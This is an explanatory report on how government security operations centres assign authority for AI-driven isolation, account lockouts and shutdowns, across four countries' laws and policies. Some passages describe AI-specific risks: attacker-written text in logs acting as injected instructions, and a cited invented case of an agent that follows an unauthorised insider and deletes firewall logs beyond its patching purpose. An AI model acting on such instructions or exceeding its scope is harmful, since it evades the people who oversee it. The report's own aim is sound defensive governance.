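# Who may authorise AI-assisted isolation and escalation in government security operations centres

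## What is being decided, and by whom, in a government security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Software on laptops, servers, networks and login systems sends the team alerts. Its analysts work out which alerts point to a real attack and act on those. In a few seconds, an analyst at a console can cut a computer off the network, lock a colleague out of every system she uses, or take a public website offline.

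AI systems can now do part of this work, and some of them act without waiting for a person. A government agency that uses one has to specify who may authorise each action, and naming the SOC as a whole is not enough. A SOC protects systems it does not own, as the training company SANS points out in its notes to a podcast on the subject, and it can quickly become ineffective without clear authority to act. The usual remedy is a charter, which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes as the written guidance that grants a SOC its authority. A charter that grants authority only in general terms does not specify which person may order which action, at what hour and on whose systems.

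### One alert, from detection to recovery

Suppose an alert arrives at two in the morning from a caseworker's laptop at a benefits agency. An unfamiliar program has started reading the passwords stored on the laptop.

| Stage | What happens | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software flags the program | Which behaviour is suspicious enough to raise an alert |
| Triage | An analyst checks whether the program is a known tool | Whether to dismiss the alert or pursue it, and how urgently |
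| Investigation | The analyst finds the caseworker's account logging in to a file server | Whether to declare an incident, how to rank it against others, whom to wake |
| Containment | The SOC stops the attack from spreading | Whether to act now or keep watching, and how much to cut off |
| Recovery | Technicians rebuild the laptop and reset the passwords | When each system is safe to reconnect |

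Whoever tuned the monitoring software, not the night shift, made the decision in the top row, perhaps months earlier. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to tune until false alarms and missed attacks both fall to acceptable levels, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Dismissal can also happen by default. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The figure is second-hand and not specific to government, but it would mean that nobody examines about 3,000 alerts a day.

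Nelson and colleagues describe judging an incident's overall risk and ranking it accordingly as perhaps the most critical decision points in the process. They suggest considering factors such as how critical the system is, how badly the attack affects its functions and data, how far the attacker has got, and how recoverable the damage looks. An analyst can see some of this on a screen but often cannot tell how much depends on the system. The service owner (the official responsible for the public service that runs on it) usually can.

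Another decision is whether to act now or keep watching. Cutting the attacker off limits the damage, while a few more hours of observation may reveal other machines the attacker already controls. If the analyst passes the question to someone with more authority, she is escalating it. The NIST guide calls this "elevation" and uses "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames, so anyone reading it alongside an agency's own plan should check which sense the plan uses.

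The guide gives little detail on who should take each of these decisions. It states that leadership may hold authority over high-impact actions, such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services, and that the incident response policy should set out which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. It leaves the rest to the organisation.

### What people lose when a system goes dark

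Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading. Isolation is containment that cuts a device, a network segment or a whole service off from the rest of the network. Disabling an account similarly cuts off a person's access, so it belongs on the same scale.

To isolate one laptop, the SOC typically instructs security software on the machine to block all traffic except its own link to the console. Analysts can keep investigating and can release the laptop with one command. Until they do, a caseworker who uses that laptop has no email or case files. If a colleague can lend her a spare machine, she loses about an hour of work.

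Disabling her account has a wider effect, because it also locks her out on the spare machine and her phone. Analysts also have to end any open sessions, or an attacker who has logged in may stay logged in. Some accounts belong to programs rather than people. If the SOC disables the account that a payment system uses to fetch bank details overnight, the payments may not go out, although the action looks no bigger on the console than locking out a caseworker.

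A network segment is a group of machines behind a common boundary, such as one office or one set of servers. Isolating a segment cuts off every machine inside it, most of which may be healthy, and disrupts people outside who rely on its file stores or databases. Isolating a whole public service harms claimants most. They cannot apply, report a change or see what the agency owes them, and their deadlines may keep running. Staff can fall back on telephones and paper, but they can handle only a fraction of the usual volume. Reconnecting a whole service also takes longer, because technicians have to restart its parts in order and somebody has to clear the backlog.

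A wrongful isolation, in which the system was not under attack, causes all the same losses and brings the agency no benefit.

### Gathering evidence, recommending, acting

An AI system can enter the laptop case in three roles. As an evidence gatherer, it searches the logs, connects the password alert with the login on the file server, and drafts a summary for the analyst. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, study AI that writes search queries over security data. They point out that a faulty query can do less damage than automation that isolates devices or disables accounts, but it can still expose sensitive personal data, run up costs or lead the analyst to a wrong conclusion. The logs themselves pose a subtler hazard, because filenames, web addresses and email subjects may contain text that the attacker wrote, which the AI system has to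 treat as evidence and never as instructions. They propose separating the AI system's planning from the execution of its queries. They offer this as a plausible design and do not claim to have shown that it works across real SOCs.

In the recommending role, the system proposes that the SOC isolate the laptop, then waits for approval. The Australian government's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) suggests this use for uncertain cases, with human responders reviewing the proposal. In the acting role, the system isolates the laptop itself. The same guidance foresees AI running several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) in parallel and at machine speed, while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions.

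The Australian guidance then gives two rules that are hard to apply together. It calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", and it limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating one laptop is likely to be one of the most common actions a SOC takes. It changes the laptop's state, but it is also narrow and reversible, and an agency could approve it in advance. Perhaps the advance approval is meant to count as the human approval, but the guidance leaves this unclear, so each agency has to decide for itself.

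Mohsin and colleagues set out a finer grading of five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and illustrate it with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC. But the three roles are more useful for assigning authority, because each gives the AI system a different part of the decision.

### Decision rights on paper and in practice

A decision right is the recognised authority of a named role to propose, authorise, veto, carry out or reverse a given action. The idea that different people can hold different parts of one decision comes from the economics of organisations. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (generating the proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the decision makers' performance). In the laptop case,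 the AI system initiates by recommending isolation, a duty manager ratifies by approving it, security software implements it, and a reviewer monitors the next morning. The scheme has no separate step for reversal, but a SOC needs one because somebody must have the right to reconnect the laptop, and that need not be the person who approved isolating it.

Fama and Jensen call the initiation and implementation of decisions decision management, and their ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that where decision makers do not bear the main financial consequences of their choices, the organisations that survive separate management from control. One person may manage some decisions and control others, but nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. They find the two combined mainly in small firms where the person who decides also bears the loss.

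The analysis covers only private organisations, and its argument rests on survival in competition, a test that a benefits agency does not face. The reason behind the thesis applies better, because an analyst who wrongly shuts down a claims service does not miss a payment as the claimants do. So an AI system may reasonably both propose an isolation and carry it out, provided that somebody else ratifies and monitors the decision. Ratification can be given in advance through standing authority, which is permission to take a defined action under defined conditions without asking again.

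A formal right to decide may not show who controls the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the options, and a subordinate has probability *e* of learning enough to propose one. If the superior is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. This is her best course as long as their aims overlap to some degree. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the superior keeps the formal right.

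The subordinate could instead be an AI system that sends a duty manager sixty recommendations to isolate laptops in one night. Checking one properly takes fifteen minutes, and her other work leaves her two hours, so she checks eight. All eight look right, and she approves all sixty. The log records her as the approver of every isolation, and she could have refused any of them, but in fifty-two cases the recommendation alone determines the outcome. With *E* at 8/60 and *e* at 1, the AI system has real authority over 87% of the decisions but no formal authority.

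Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both make this more likely, and both are common on a SOC night shift. The other half of their theory, that a human subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, has no obvious counterpart in software. A perfect acceptance rate does not prove that a manager rubber-stamped the recommendations, because a manager who examined all sixty and agreed with every one would leave the same list of approvals. To tell the difference, a reviewer would need to know how long the manager spent on the evidence.

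### Short schemes, long chains and where the person stands

Arrangements for these rights range from light delegation schemes to heavy approval chains. A delegation scheme is a short table of standing authorities, with one authoriser for each action and review afterwards. In an approval chain, two or more people must agree, usually in sequence, before anyone acts. An agency might let a single analyst isolate a laptop but require three signatures before anyone takes the claims service offline.

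Requiring more signatures may not lead to more checking. Aghion and Tirole argue that when several superiors share the benefit of catching a bad proposal, each has less reason to look. Under some assumptions about how hard checking is, the group ends up less well informed than one person alone would be. If the effort rises very steeply as any one person checks more, the group ends up better informed.

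How many people must authorise an action is separate from when a person gets involved. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the AI system acts. Under supervised action, or "human on the loop", the AI system acts first while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. An approval chain always involves prior approval. A delegation scheme can use either form. For example, the table may name one analyst who must click "approve" before a laptop goes offline, or it may let the AI system isolate the laptop and name the analyst who can release it.

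Supervised action resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, where the subordinate starts without asking and the superior can halt the work later at some loss. The superior steps in only when the mistake would do more harm than reversing it, so smaller mistakes stand. The value of supervision therefore depends on how easily the action can be reversed. Releasing a laptop takes one command, so a person watching can correct almost any error she notices. If a claims service takes a day to restart, much of the harm from a wrongful isolation is already unavoidable by the time she objects.

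### What is different about government

Most of this would also apply to a bank, but a bank's board can authorise its SOC to disconnect anything the bank owns, whereas an agency usually has to trace its authority to a statute or to a policy made under one. Interrupting a service can also have different consequences. A retailer that closes its website for a day loses sales to competitors, while an agency may miss a legal deadline for paying benefits that claimants cannot get elsewhere.

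Many SOCs, in government and elsewhere, use contractors to cover some or all of their hours, especially nights. Nelson and colleagues note that a contractor may spot an attack sooner than the agency would because it can correlate events across its customers. Because the contractor also often has privileged access to the agency's systems, they want the contract to define its authority to act on the agency's behalf and any limits on operational decisions, such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident. Without such terms, the analyst who sees the laptop alert at two in the morning may be technically able to shut down the whole claims service without clear authority to isolate even one machine. If the contractor also supplies the AI system, the same uncertainty applies to whatever that system does on its own.

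A central agency, such as a national cyber security body, may also have its own powers to demand information from a department or direct it to disconnect a product, and it may detect an attack on several departments before any of them does. If a department lists only its own staff as authorisers and such an instruction arrives at night, neither the contractor's analyst nor the AI system can determine from the list whether to follow it.

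## Where the legal power to isolate a government system comes from

In the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, law or central policy makes the head of an agency responsible for the security of its systems. A shift lead who cuts a laptop off the network is therefore using the agency head's power. She has that power only if each person between them has passed it on.

### Following the power down to the shift lead

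The power to isolate a system begins with the statute or policy that makes the agency head responsible for the systems it covers. The agency head then delegates authority in writing to the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the agency's security programme. That delegation may cover only setting policy and reporting on compliance, which does not include taking a colleague's system offline. The CISO in turn delegates through another document, usually the SOC charter or the decision table, which lists each response action with its authoriser, alternate, limits and reversal rule. This document must authorise the shift lead's role to take specific actions on specific systems. Nobody can delegate more power than they hold, so the decision table cannot give the shift lead a power that the CISO was never given.

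The service owner is often outside this line of authority. The CISO may be responsible for the security of the claims service, and another director for paying claimants on time. If the documents give both of them authority over the service without establishing whose decision prevails, the shift lead will discover the conflict during an attack. Usually only the agency head has the authority to resolve it.

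### United States: the agency head acts, and CISA can order her to

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. The agency head must delegate the authority to ensure compliance to the chief information officer, who designates a senior official for information security, in practice the chief information security officer (CISO). The same section makes senior officials responsible for securing the systems that support their own operations. The CISO and the official in charge of claims operations therefore both have responsibility for the security of the claims service. FISMA requires the agency to have incident response procedures, but it does not specify which of the two officials may switch the service off.

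The Department of Homeland Security can also issue orders to agencies through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction to guard against a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. CISA uses these directives for standing duties, such as fixing listed software flaws by a set date. An emergency directive can go further, but it requires a substantial threat to an agency's information security. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, the 2024 order on Ivanti devices, states that the Secretary of Homeland Security may direct an agency head to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system". A separate statute passes that power to the Director of CISA, and FISMA obliges agencies to comply. The power does not cover national security systems or systems that the Defense Department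 or the intelligence agencies operate.

Under either kind of directive, the agency's own staff disconnect the system. FISMA gives the centre one narrower power to act directly. If a threat is imminent and a directive would probably come too late, the Secretary may use the department's intrusion-prevention tools on agency systems, after judging that the threat outweighs the harm the tools could do. The Secretary may not delegate that judgment.

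### The 2024 order to disconnect Ivanti devices

Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway that lets agency staff connect to their network remotely. Ivanti Policy Secure controls which devices may join the network. On 19 January 2024, CISA issued an emergency directive about flaws in both products. By the end of the month, attackers had found ways round the recommended mitigations and detection methods. Some had also hidden traces of their activity, which made the tool agencies used to check devices for tampering less useful.

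On Wednesday 31 January, CISA ordered every agency running either Ivanti product to disconnect all instances by 11:59 pm on Friday 2 February. *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (Government Executive, 2024) reported that about 15 agencies had been identified as using the products. CISA did not require evidence that a particular device had been attacked. The checking tool could no longer reliably show that a device was clean, so waiting for proof would have left some compromised gateways connected. Some of the disconnected devices were presumably healthy, and CISA accepted those wrongful isolations in advance. Agency staff who relied on the gateways needed another way to connect.

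The order also restricted reconnection. Before returning a device to service, an agency had to reset it to factory condition, rebuild it on a supported version of the software, and replace every certificate, key and password that the device had exposed. It also had to assume that attackers had compromised the associated user accounts and, by 1 March, reset passwords twice for accounts held on its own servers. A shift lead who could normally release an isolated device with one command was no longer allowed to do so for these products. An AI system that reconnects a device when its alert clears would have breached the order, so an agency running one would have needed to switch that function off. The reversal rule in a decision table therefore needs an exception for systems that a central body has ordered offline.

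The order's scope also needed clarifying. On 9 February CISA issued a further direction, *ED 24-01* (2024), which told agencies that had put the products back into service to install a new update by 12 February. Two days later FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, sent cloud providers its *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024), which emphasised that the emergency directive covered providers that maintain federal information. An agency that had disconnected every Ivanti device in its own buildings could therefore still have data behind one at a supplier.

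Outsiders cannot tell from the direction how many agencies met the Friday deadline. It required agencies to report their status to CISA by the following Monday, and CISA to send a cross-agency report by 1 June to four senior officials, including the National Cyber Director, but it did not provide for a public version. The case is good evidence that a central body can lawfully order a government-wide disconnection within days, but much weaker evidence of how fast agencies comply.

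### Canada: the business owner, the deputy head and the Chief Information Officer

Canada's rules are more explicit about who may disconnect a system. The Government of Canada's Cyber Security Event Management Plan, in effect since October 2023, covers shutting down systems, disconnecting them from networks and disabling accounts. The business owners of the affected assets may take these actions, or their chain of command may direct them, up to the deputy head, the department's most senior official. Under the plan, departments should also document who makes these decisions so that they can act quickly.

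That sentence mentions neither the SOC nor the official whom each deputy head must designate to lead the department's cyber security, a requirement that the Government of Canada's *Guideline on Service and Digital* describes. On a plain reading, a Canadian shift lead needs either the business owner's advance permission or a direction from the deputy head. Business owners can give that permission as standing authority, but someone has to get each owner's signature, so a department with forty business owners may find one instruction from the deputy head easier.

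Above the department, the Chief Information Officer of Canada can direct a deputy head to respond to a cyber event in a specific way. The Policy on Service and Digital, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued under the Financial Administration Act, sets out this power. According to *Part III* of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians' 2022 report on government cyber defence, it includes ensuring that systems which put the government at risk "are disconnected or removed, when warranted". The Treasury Board amended the policy in August 2025, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital* (2025) describes the changes as clarifying the role of organisations that provide internal services to other departments. The event plan, last updated in December 2025, still gives the Chief Information Officer the power to disconnect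 systems.

Two teams help decide when that power is needed. The plan sorts events into four levels, from a single department's problem to a national emergency. At level 2, officials from the Treasury Board Secretariat and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lead a coordination team, and at level 3 a more senior management team joins it. Possible responses at level 3 include disconnecting systems from government networks. Both teams advise the Chief Information Officer but cannot order a disconnection, so a department that receives an urgent request from either team should ask whether the Chief Information Officer has issued a direction. *Part IV* of the same National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians report describes a third body in the 2019 version of the plan, a committee of assistant deputy ministers. The current version no longer lists that committee among the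 governance bodies.

Shared Services Canada runs networks for much of the federal government and may block threats on them. During an event, it coordinates with its partners to determine whether infrastructure it runs has to be shut down or isolated. A department may therefore own a service that Shared Services Canada can physically disconnect. In that case, the department's decision table needs an entry for Shared Services Canada, including a telephone number that is answered at night.

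The power also does not cover every federal organisation. In 2022 the parliamentarians counted 110 organisations under the policy on which the event plan rests and 87 under the policy that lets the Chief Information Officer order a disconnection. At least 23 organisations therefore came under the plan but not the power. Crown corporations, which the government owns but which operate on a private-sector model, came under neither. The counts may have changed, but the Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) found that federal organisations were still not all subject to the same security policies. Of 204 organisations, 119 did not have to use Shared Services Canada's internet service, and only 63 of the 85 that had to use it did so. The power is also of little use if the people who hold it do not know that they need it. The audit found that poor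 information sharing between the three central bodies delayed the response to an attack in January 2024, which gave the attacker longer access to personal information.

Treasury Board policy is enforced administratively. The possible consequences for a department that ignores it range from persuasion to reorganisation or dismissal, but the Secretariat gave the parliamentarians no example of having imposed any. A later policy review by the Government of Canada (2026) found few direct contradictions between Treasury Board policies, but found uncertainty about which requirements take precedence. A department that reads one policy as protecting continuity of service and another as requiring disconnection would be unsure which to follow during an incident.

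### United Kingdom: strong accountability, an unfinished power to direct

In the United Kingdom, the accounting officer is the permanent secretary or chief executive with overall accountability for an organisation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) makes that official personally accountable for the organisation's cyber risk. The accounting officer must appoint a CISO with authority to manage security across the whole organisation, a separate chief digital and information officer, and a board member who understands cyber security. Appointing a CISO without power to act does not meet this requirement. The plan lets the accounting officer decide what the CISO's authority covers, so the accounting officer must still write down whether it includes taking a public service offline.

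Most departments are also lead departments for other bodies. A health department, for example, is the lead for hospitals, and a local government department is the lead for councils. The lead department sets a risk appetite for its sector and must make sure that its bodies have suitable arrangements for responding to incidents. The plan acknowledges that these bodies remain responsible for their own security and may have some independence. To disconnect a council's housing system, a department's SOC would need a power in the sector's own legislation, a contract or an agreement with the council, because the department's status as lead is not a safe basis for doing so.

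At the centre, the new Government Cyber Unit manages risks too large for one organisation, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) within it coordinates the response to incidents that cross departments. Decisions stay at "the lowest possible level". The plan's next steps include a clear mandate for GC3 to direct response and recovery across government, in a first phase running to spring 2027, so in January 2026 ministers regarded that mandate as not yet established. The ministerial statement that launched the plan, UK Parliament's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), also describes the Unit as holding departments to account and coordinating the response.

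The UK government has since issued the incident response plan that is meant to settle roles, the *Government Cyber Incident Response Plan (G-CIRP)*. Its public page says the plan makes clear to departments what to do and whom to notify, but only readers who sign in can open the plan itself, so outsiders cannot check whether it lets GC3 order an isolation. Departmental staff, who can open it, should check whether it uses the word "direct" and which official would receive any direction.

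### Australia: directions under a policy framework

Australia has a central power to direct government entities, but it rests on policy. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires the head of a non-corporate Commonwealth entity (broadly, a department or agency that is legally part of the Commonwealth) to govern it consistently with government policy, including the Protective Security Policy Framework. The framework makes the head answerable for the entity's security, requires a chief security officer and a chief information security officer, and allows the Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs to issue directions that entities must follow.

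For example, a direction issued under this power in February 2025 required entities to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government systems and devices and to prevent their further use. It legally resembles the Ivanti order, since in both cases a central official names a product and agencies remove it. But the government had time to assess the DeepSeek risk, so the direction is poor evidence of how well the power would work during an attack. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which have their own legal personality, generally fall outside the mandatory scheme, as do state governments.

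| | Who holds the power inside the agency | Who can order the agency from outside | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agency head, then the chief information officer and CISO | Director of CISA, by directive | Defence, intelligence and national security systems |
| Canada | Business owner, or the chain of command up to the deputy head | Chief Information Officer of Canada | Organisations outside the Policy on Service and Digital |
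| United Kingdom | Accounting officer, then the CISO | GC3 coordinates; its mandate to direct was still a next step in January 2026 | Autonomous bodies such as councils |
| Australia | Head of the entity, then the chief security officer and CISO | Secretary of Home Affairs, by direction | Corporate entities and state governments |

The orders in the table normally pass through the agency head, and even the urgent Ivanti order allowed more than two days. That is too slow for the caseworker's laptop. In the first minutes of an attack, the authority to isolate it can come only from the agency's own documents.

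### Whether a contractor's analyst may order isolation

The person on the overnight shift often works for a contractor, but US law reserves some work for federal employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The definition includes exercising discretion in applying government authority and making value judgments on the government's behalf. It normally excludes gathering information, giving advice, and internal work that is mainly "ministerial", meaning that it follows set instructions. The Act lists building security as an example of ministerial work.

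A contractor analyst may investigate an alert and recommend isolation, but it is less clear whether the analyst may order it. The most useful test is in Policy Letter 11-01, which the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued in 2011. A contractor's discretion is inherently governmental when it commits the government to one course of action among several, unless existing policies or orders already set the range of acceptable decisions and agency officials keep final approval or regular oversight.

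Suppose the agency's decision table allows the analyst to isolate any single staff laptop on which security software has detected password theft, for up to four hours, with a federal manager reviewing each case the next morning. This probably passes the test, because the analyst uses judgment only within a range that officials have set and continue to supervise. Taking the claims service offline probably fails it, because the analyst would have to weigh stolen records against late payments, and officials can't settle that in advance for every case. A federal official should make that decision, so the agency has to keep one on call whenever none is on shift.

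A contractor that passes the test still needs its contract to grant it authority, as Nelson and colleagues recommend in the NIST guide, and the agency must itself hold any power it grants. Canada's position is similar. Its event plan calls for suppliers to respond quickly to incidents that affect government information, but their contracts determine how they manage those incidents.

### Whether an official can delegate to software

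It is harder to say who decided to isolate a laptop when an AI system does it with nobody watching than when a human analyst does it, whoever employs her.

British public law already allows someone other than the named decision maker to decide. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge because ministers have too many functions to perform in person. A responsible official may therefore act in the minister's name, and the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The minister remains answerable to Parliament for it. However, in *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a detention order was invalid because the legislation required the minister to consider it personally.

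*Carltona* depends on officials whom a minister chooses and answers for, and who can exercise judgment on the minister's behalf. Nobody can hold software responsible in that way, so the case is not legal authority for treating it as an official.

The Full Federal Court of Australia's 2018 decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* supports the same conclusion. A tax officer used a computer template to send Mr Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, which included an estimate of the interest. He paid, but the authority later pursued him for more interest, arguing that no one had ever decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed. They held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never considered waiving the interest.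 Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to machines carrying out some or all of the process, and he worried about letting an authority disown what its systems had told people.

On the majority's reasoning, software that isolates a laptop makes no decision when it acts, so an agency that wants to point to a decision has to find an earlier one. I think the case law as a whole best supports the view that the official decides when she signs the rule specifying which machines may be isolated, on what evidence and for how long. She has then gone through the mental process, the signed decision table expresses its result, and the software carries it out. Standing authority already takes this form, so no new legal mechanism is needed.

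The argument weakens as the rule becomes vaguer. An official who authorises isolation whenever a named program reads stored passwords knows what she has decided. If she instead authorises it whenever an AI model is more than 95% confident of an attack, she has set only the threshold, and the grounds for each isolation come from the model. Without limits on the consequences, she has nearly handed over the judgment. With them, she can still make the decision substantially her own. If the software may isolate only staff laptops, no more than five in an hour and each for at most four hours, she knows the worst outcome she has approved, even though she cannot predict which laptops it will isolate.

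In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that an official with a statutory discretion may adopt a general policy, provided that she remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. An automatic isolation that no one can question or lift until it expires would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Naming a person who can hear objections and reverse the isolation resolves the problem.

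It is uncertain how much of this a court would apply to a SOC. An agency that isolates its own laptop is mostly managing its own equipment and decides nothing about anyone's legal rights. The question becomes more serious if the software locks claimants out of their online accounts or closes the claims portal on the day of a deadline. Legislation sometimes expressly provides for decisions by computer. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, and Australia's social security legislation treats certain computer decisions as the Secretary's own. An agency should be slow to rely on those provisions for its SOC, because they concern decisions about benefits and a security tool that locks out a claimant has not obviously made one.

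### Whether AI rules cover security tools

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. A published three-tier approval scheme for AI actions in SOCs cites this article. None of the four governments compared above is in the EU, so the article matters mainly to agencies in member states and to their suppliers. Even in member states, it usually does not cover a tool that isolates laptops.

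Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The nearest category in Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure. Under Recital 55, safety components protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, as a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre does. Components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create rules, but this one addresses the point directly. Article 14 therefore does not require human approval for every automated isolation. The isolation tool normally falls outside the article, and even where the article applies, it requires effective oversight, which supervised action can also provide.

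Because of the word "solely", some security tools could still be classified as high-risk. For example, software that also shuts down pumps or cooling equipment when it detects an intruder does more than cybersecurity. Annex III separately covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, and a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could fall under it, whatever its supplier calls the tool. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Much of the classification depends on the supplier's stated purpose for the tool, so an agency should check it.

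The US rule is more likely to apply. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including access to critical government services, the safety of critical infrastructure, and privacy. The test depends on the effect of the action, so a tool's security purpose does not determine whether it qualifies. Isolating one caseworker's laptop is unlikely to qualify. Taking the claims service offline on the AI system's recommendation may well, even if a tired manager approves it, because the recommendation could still be the principal basis for her decision. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight with a way to intervene. An agency can keep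 most of its SOC outside the category by preventing the AI system from isolating whole public services or recommending their isolation.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, and a recommendation can count as help. An administrative decision affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Blocking traffic from a hostile server does not affect these. Disabling a claimant's account might, if the claimant then cannot apply in time, and so might a prolonged lockout of an employee, if it amounted to a suspension. Where the directive applies, the department must assess the system's impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the upper two levels. A department that lets an AI system disable accounts should therefore separate staff accounts from claimants' accounts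 in its decision table, and check the claimants' accounts against the directive before granting any standing authority.

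## Sorting response actions by what a mistake would cost

Any tool that isolates machines will sometimes isolate a healthy one, so an official who signs a decision table approves some mistakes in advance. To know what she is approving, she needs a list of every action the AI system could take, each graded by the harm it would cause if the alert behind it were false.

### Listing what the system can do

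The list should start from the AI system's permissions, because a supplier's brochure and the SOC's own playbooks describe only what people expect the system to do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates the difference with an invented case. The Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the guide with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In the example, an organisation lets an AI agent write to files across its devices so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. A list based on the agent's purpose would have included installing patches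 but missed deleting logs, which its permissions also allowed.

To build the list, someone goes through each account and tool the AI system can use and writes down every command that account or tool accepts. Recommendations belong on the list too, because a busy manager may approve a recommendation to isolate a laptop without checking it, and the laptop then goes offline as it would if the system had acted alone. The list also includes actions that end a response, which can look harmless. Closing an alert can hide an attack, and releasing an isolated laptop can let the attacker back in.

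One command may need several entries. "Disable account" needs one for staff accounts and another for accounts that belong to programs, such as the one used for the overnight payments. No agency can grade thousands of machines one by one, so it is more practical to group them (staff laptops, shared file servers, parts of a public service, anything connected to physical equipment) and then pick out the exceptions. Isolating five hundred laptops is also a different action from isolating one, even if the software just repeats the same command.

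A single workflow can also mix safe and unsafe actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a practitioner's guide to deciding how much authority to give security AI, describes an agent that removes phishing emails. The agent can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion may permanently remove a genuine message. The guide also cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39% reported informal use with no policy. Many teams will therefore be listing the powers of tools they already use.

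### Six criteria and six examples

Three grades are enough for most agencies. The thresholds below would suit a benefits agency. A hospital would want shorter times.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One device or one person | One office or shared system | A whole service, or people outside the agency |
| Reversibility | One command restores the earlier state | Technicians must repair or rebuild something | Something is lost for good |
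| Time to reverse | Under an hour | The same working day | Longer |
| Effect on the public service | Claimants notice nothing | Some claimants wait longer | Claimants cannot apply or get paid |
| Loss of evidence | None | Investigators lose some detail | Investigators lose the only copy |
| Physical safety | No plausible route to injury | Injury possible if a fallback also fails | Direct risk of injury |

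Reversibility and time to reverse need separate columns because an action that can be undone with one quick command still stays in place until someone is there to give it. If the AI system wrongly isolates a laptop at 2 a.m. and the only person who may release it starts work at 9 a.m., the time to reverse is seven hours. Time to reverse should be measured from the mistake until people can work again, including the time it takes someone to notice.

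Loss of evidence is easy to overlook because it does not disrupt anyone's work that day. Switching a computer off erases its memory, which may include the attacker's program or the passwords it had collected. Wiping the disk removes almost everything else. Investigators may then be unable to tell which claimants' records the attacker read, and the agency may have to warn every claimant.

Here are six actions with grades on each criterion.

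| Action | Reach | Reversibility | Time | Service | Evidence | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add logging on one server | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Isolate one staff laptop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Disable one caseworker's account | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Isolate one office's network segment | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
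| Wipe and rebuild one infected laptop | Low | High | Medium | Low | High | Low | High |
| Shut down the payment service | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |

An action's overall grade is the worst grade in its row. Wiping a laptop deletes the user's unsaved files even if the alert was a false alarm, and destroys the evidence if it was genuine. An average would still make the wipe look fairly safe, because it affects only one person and no claimant notices.

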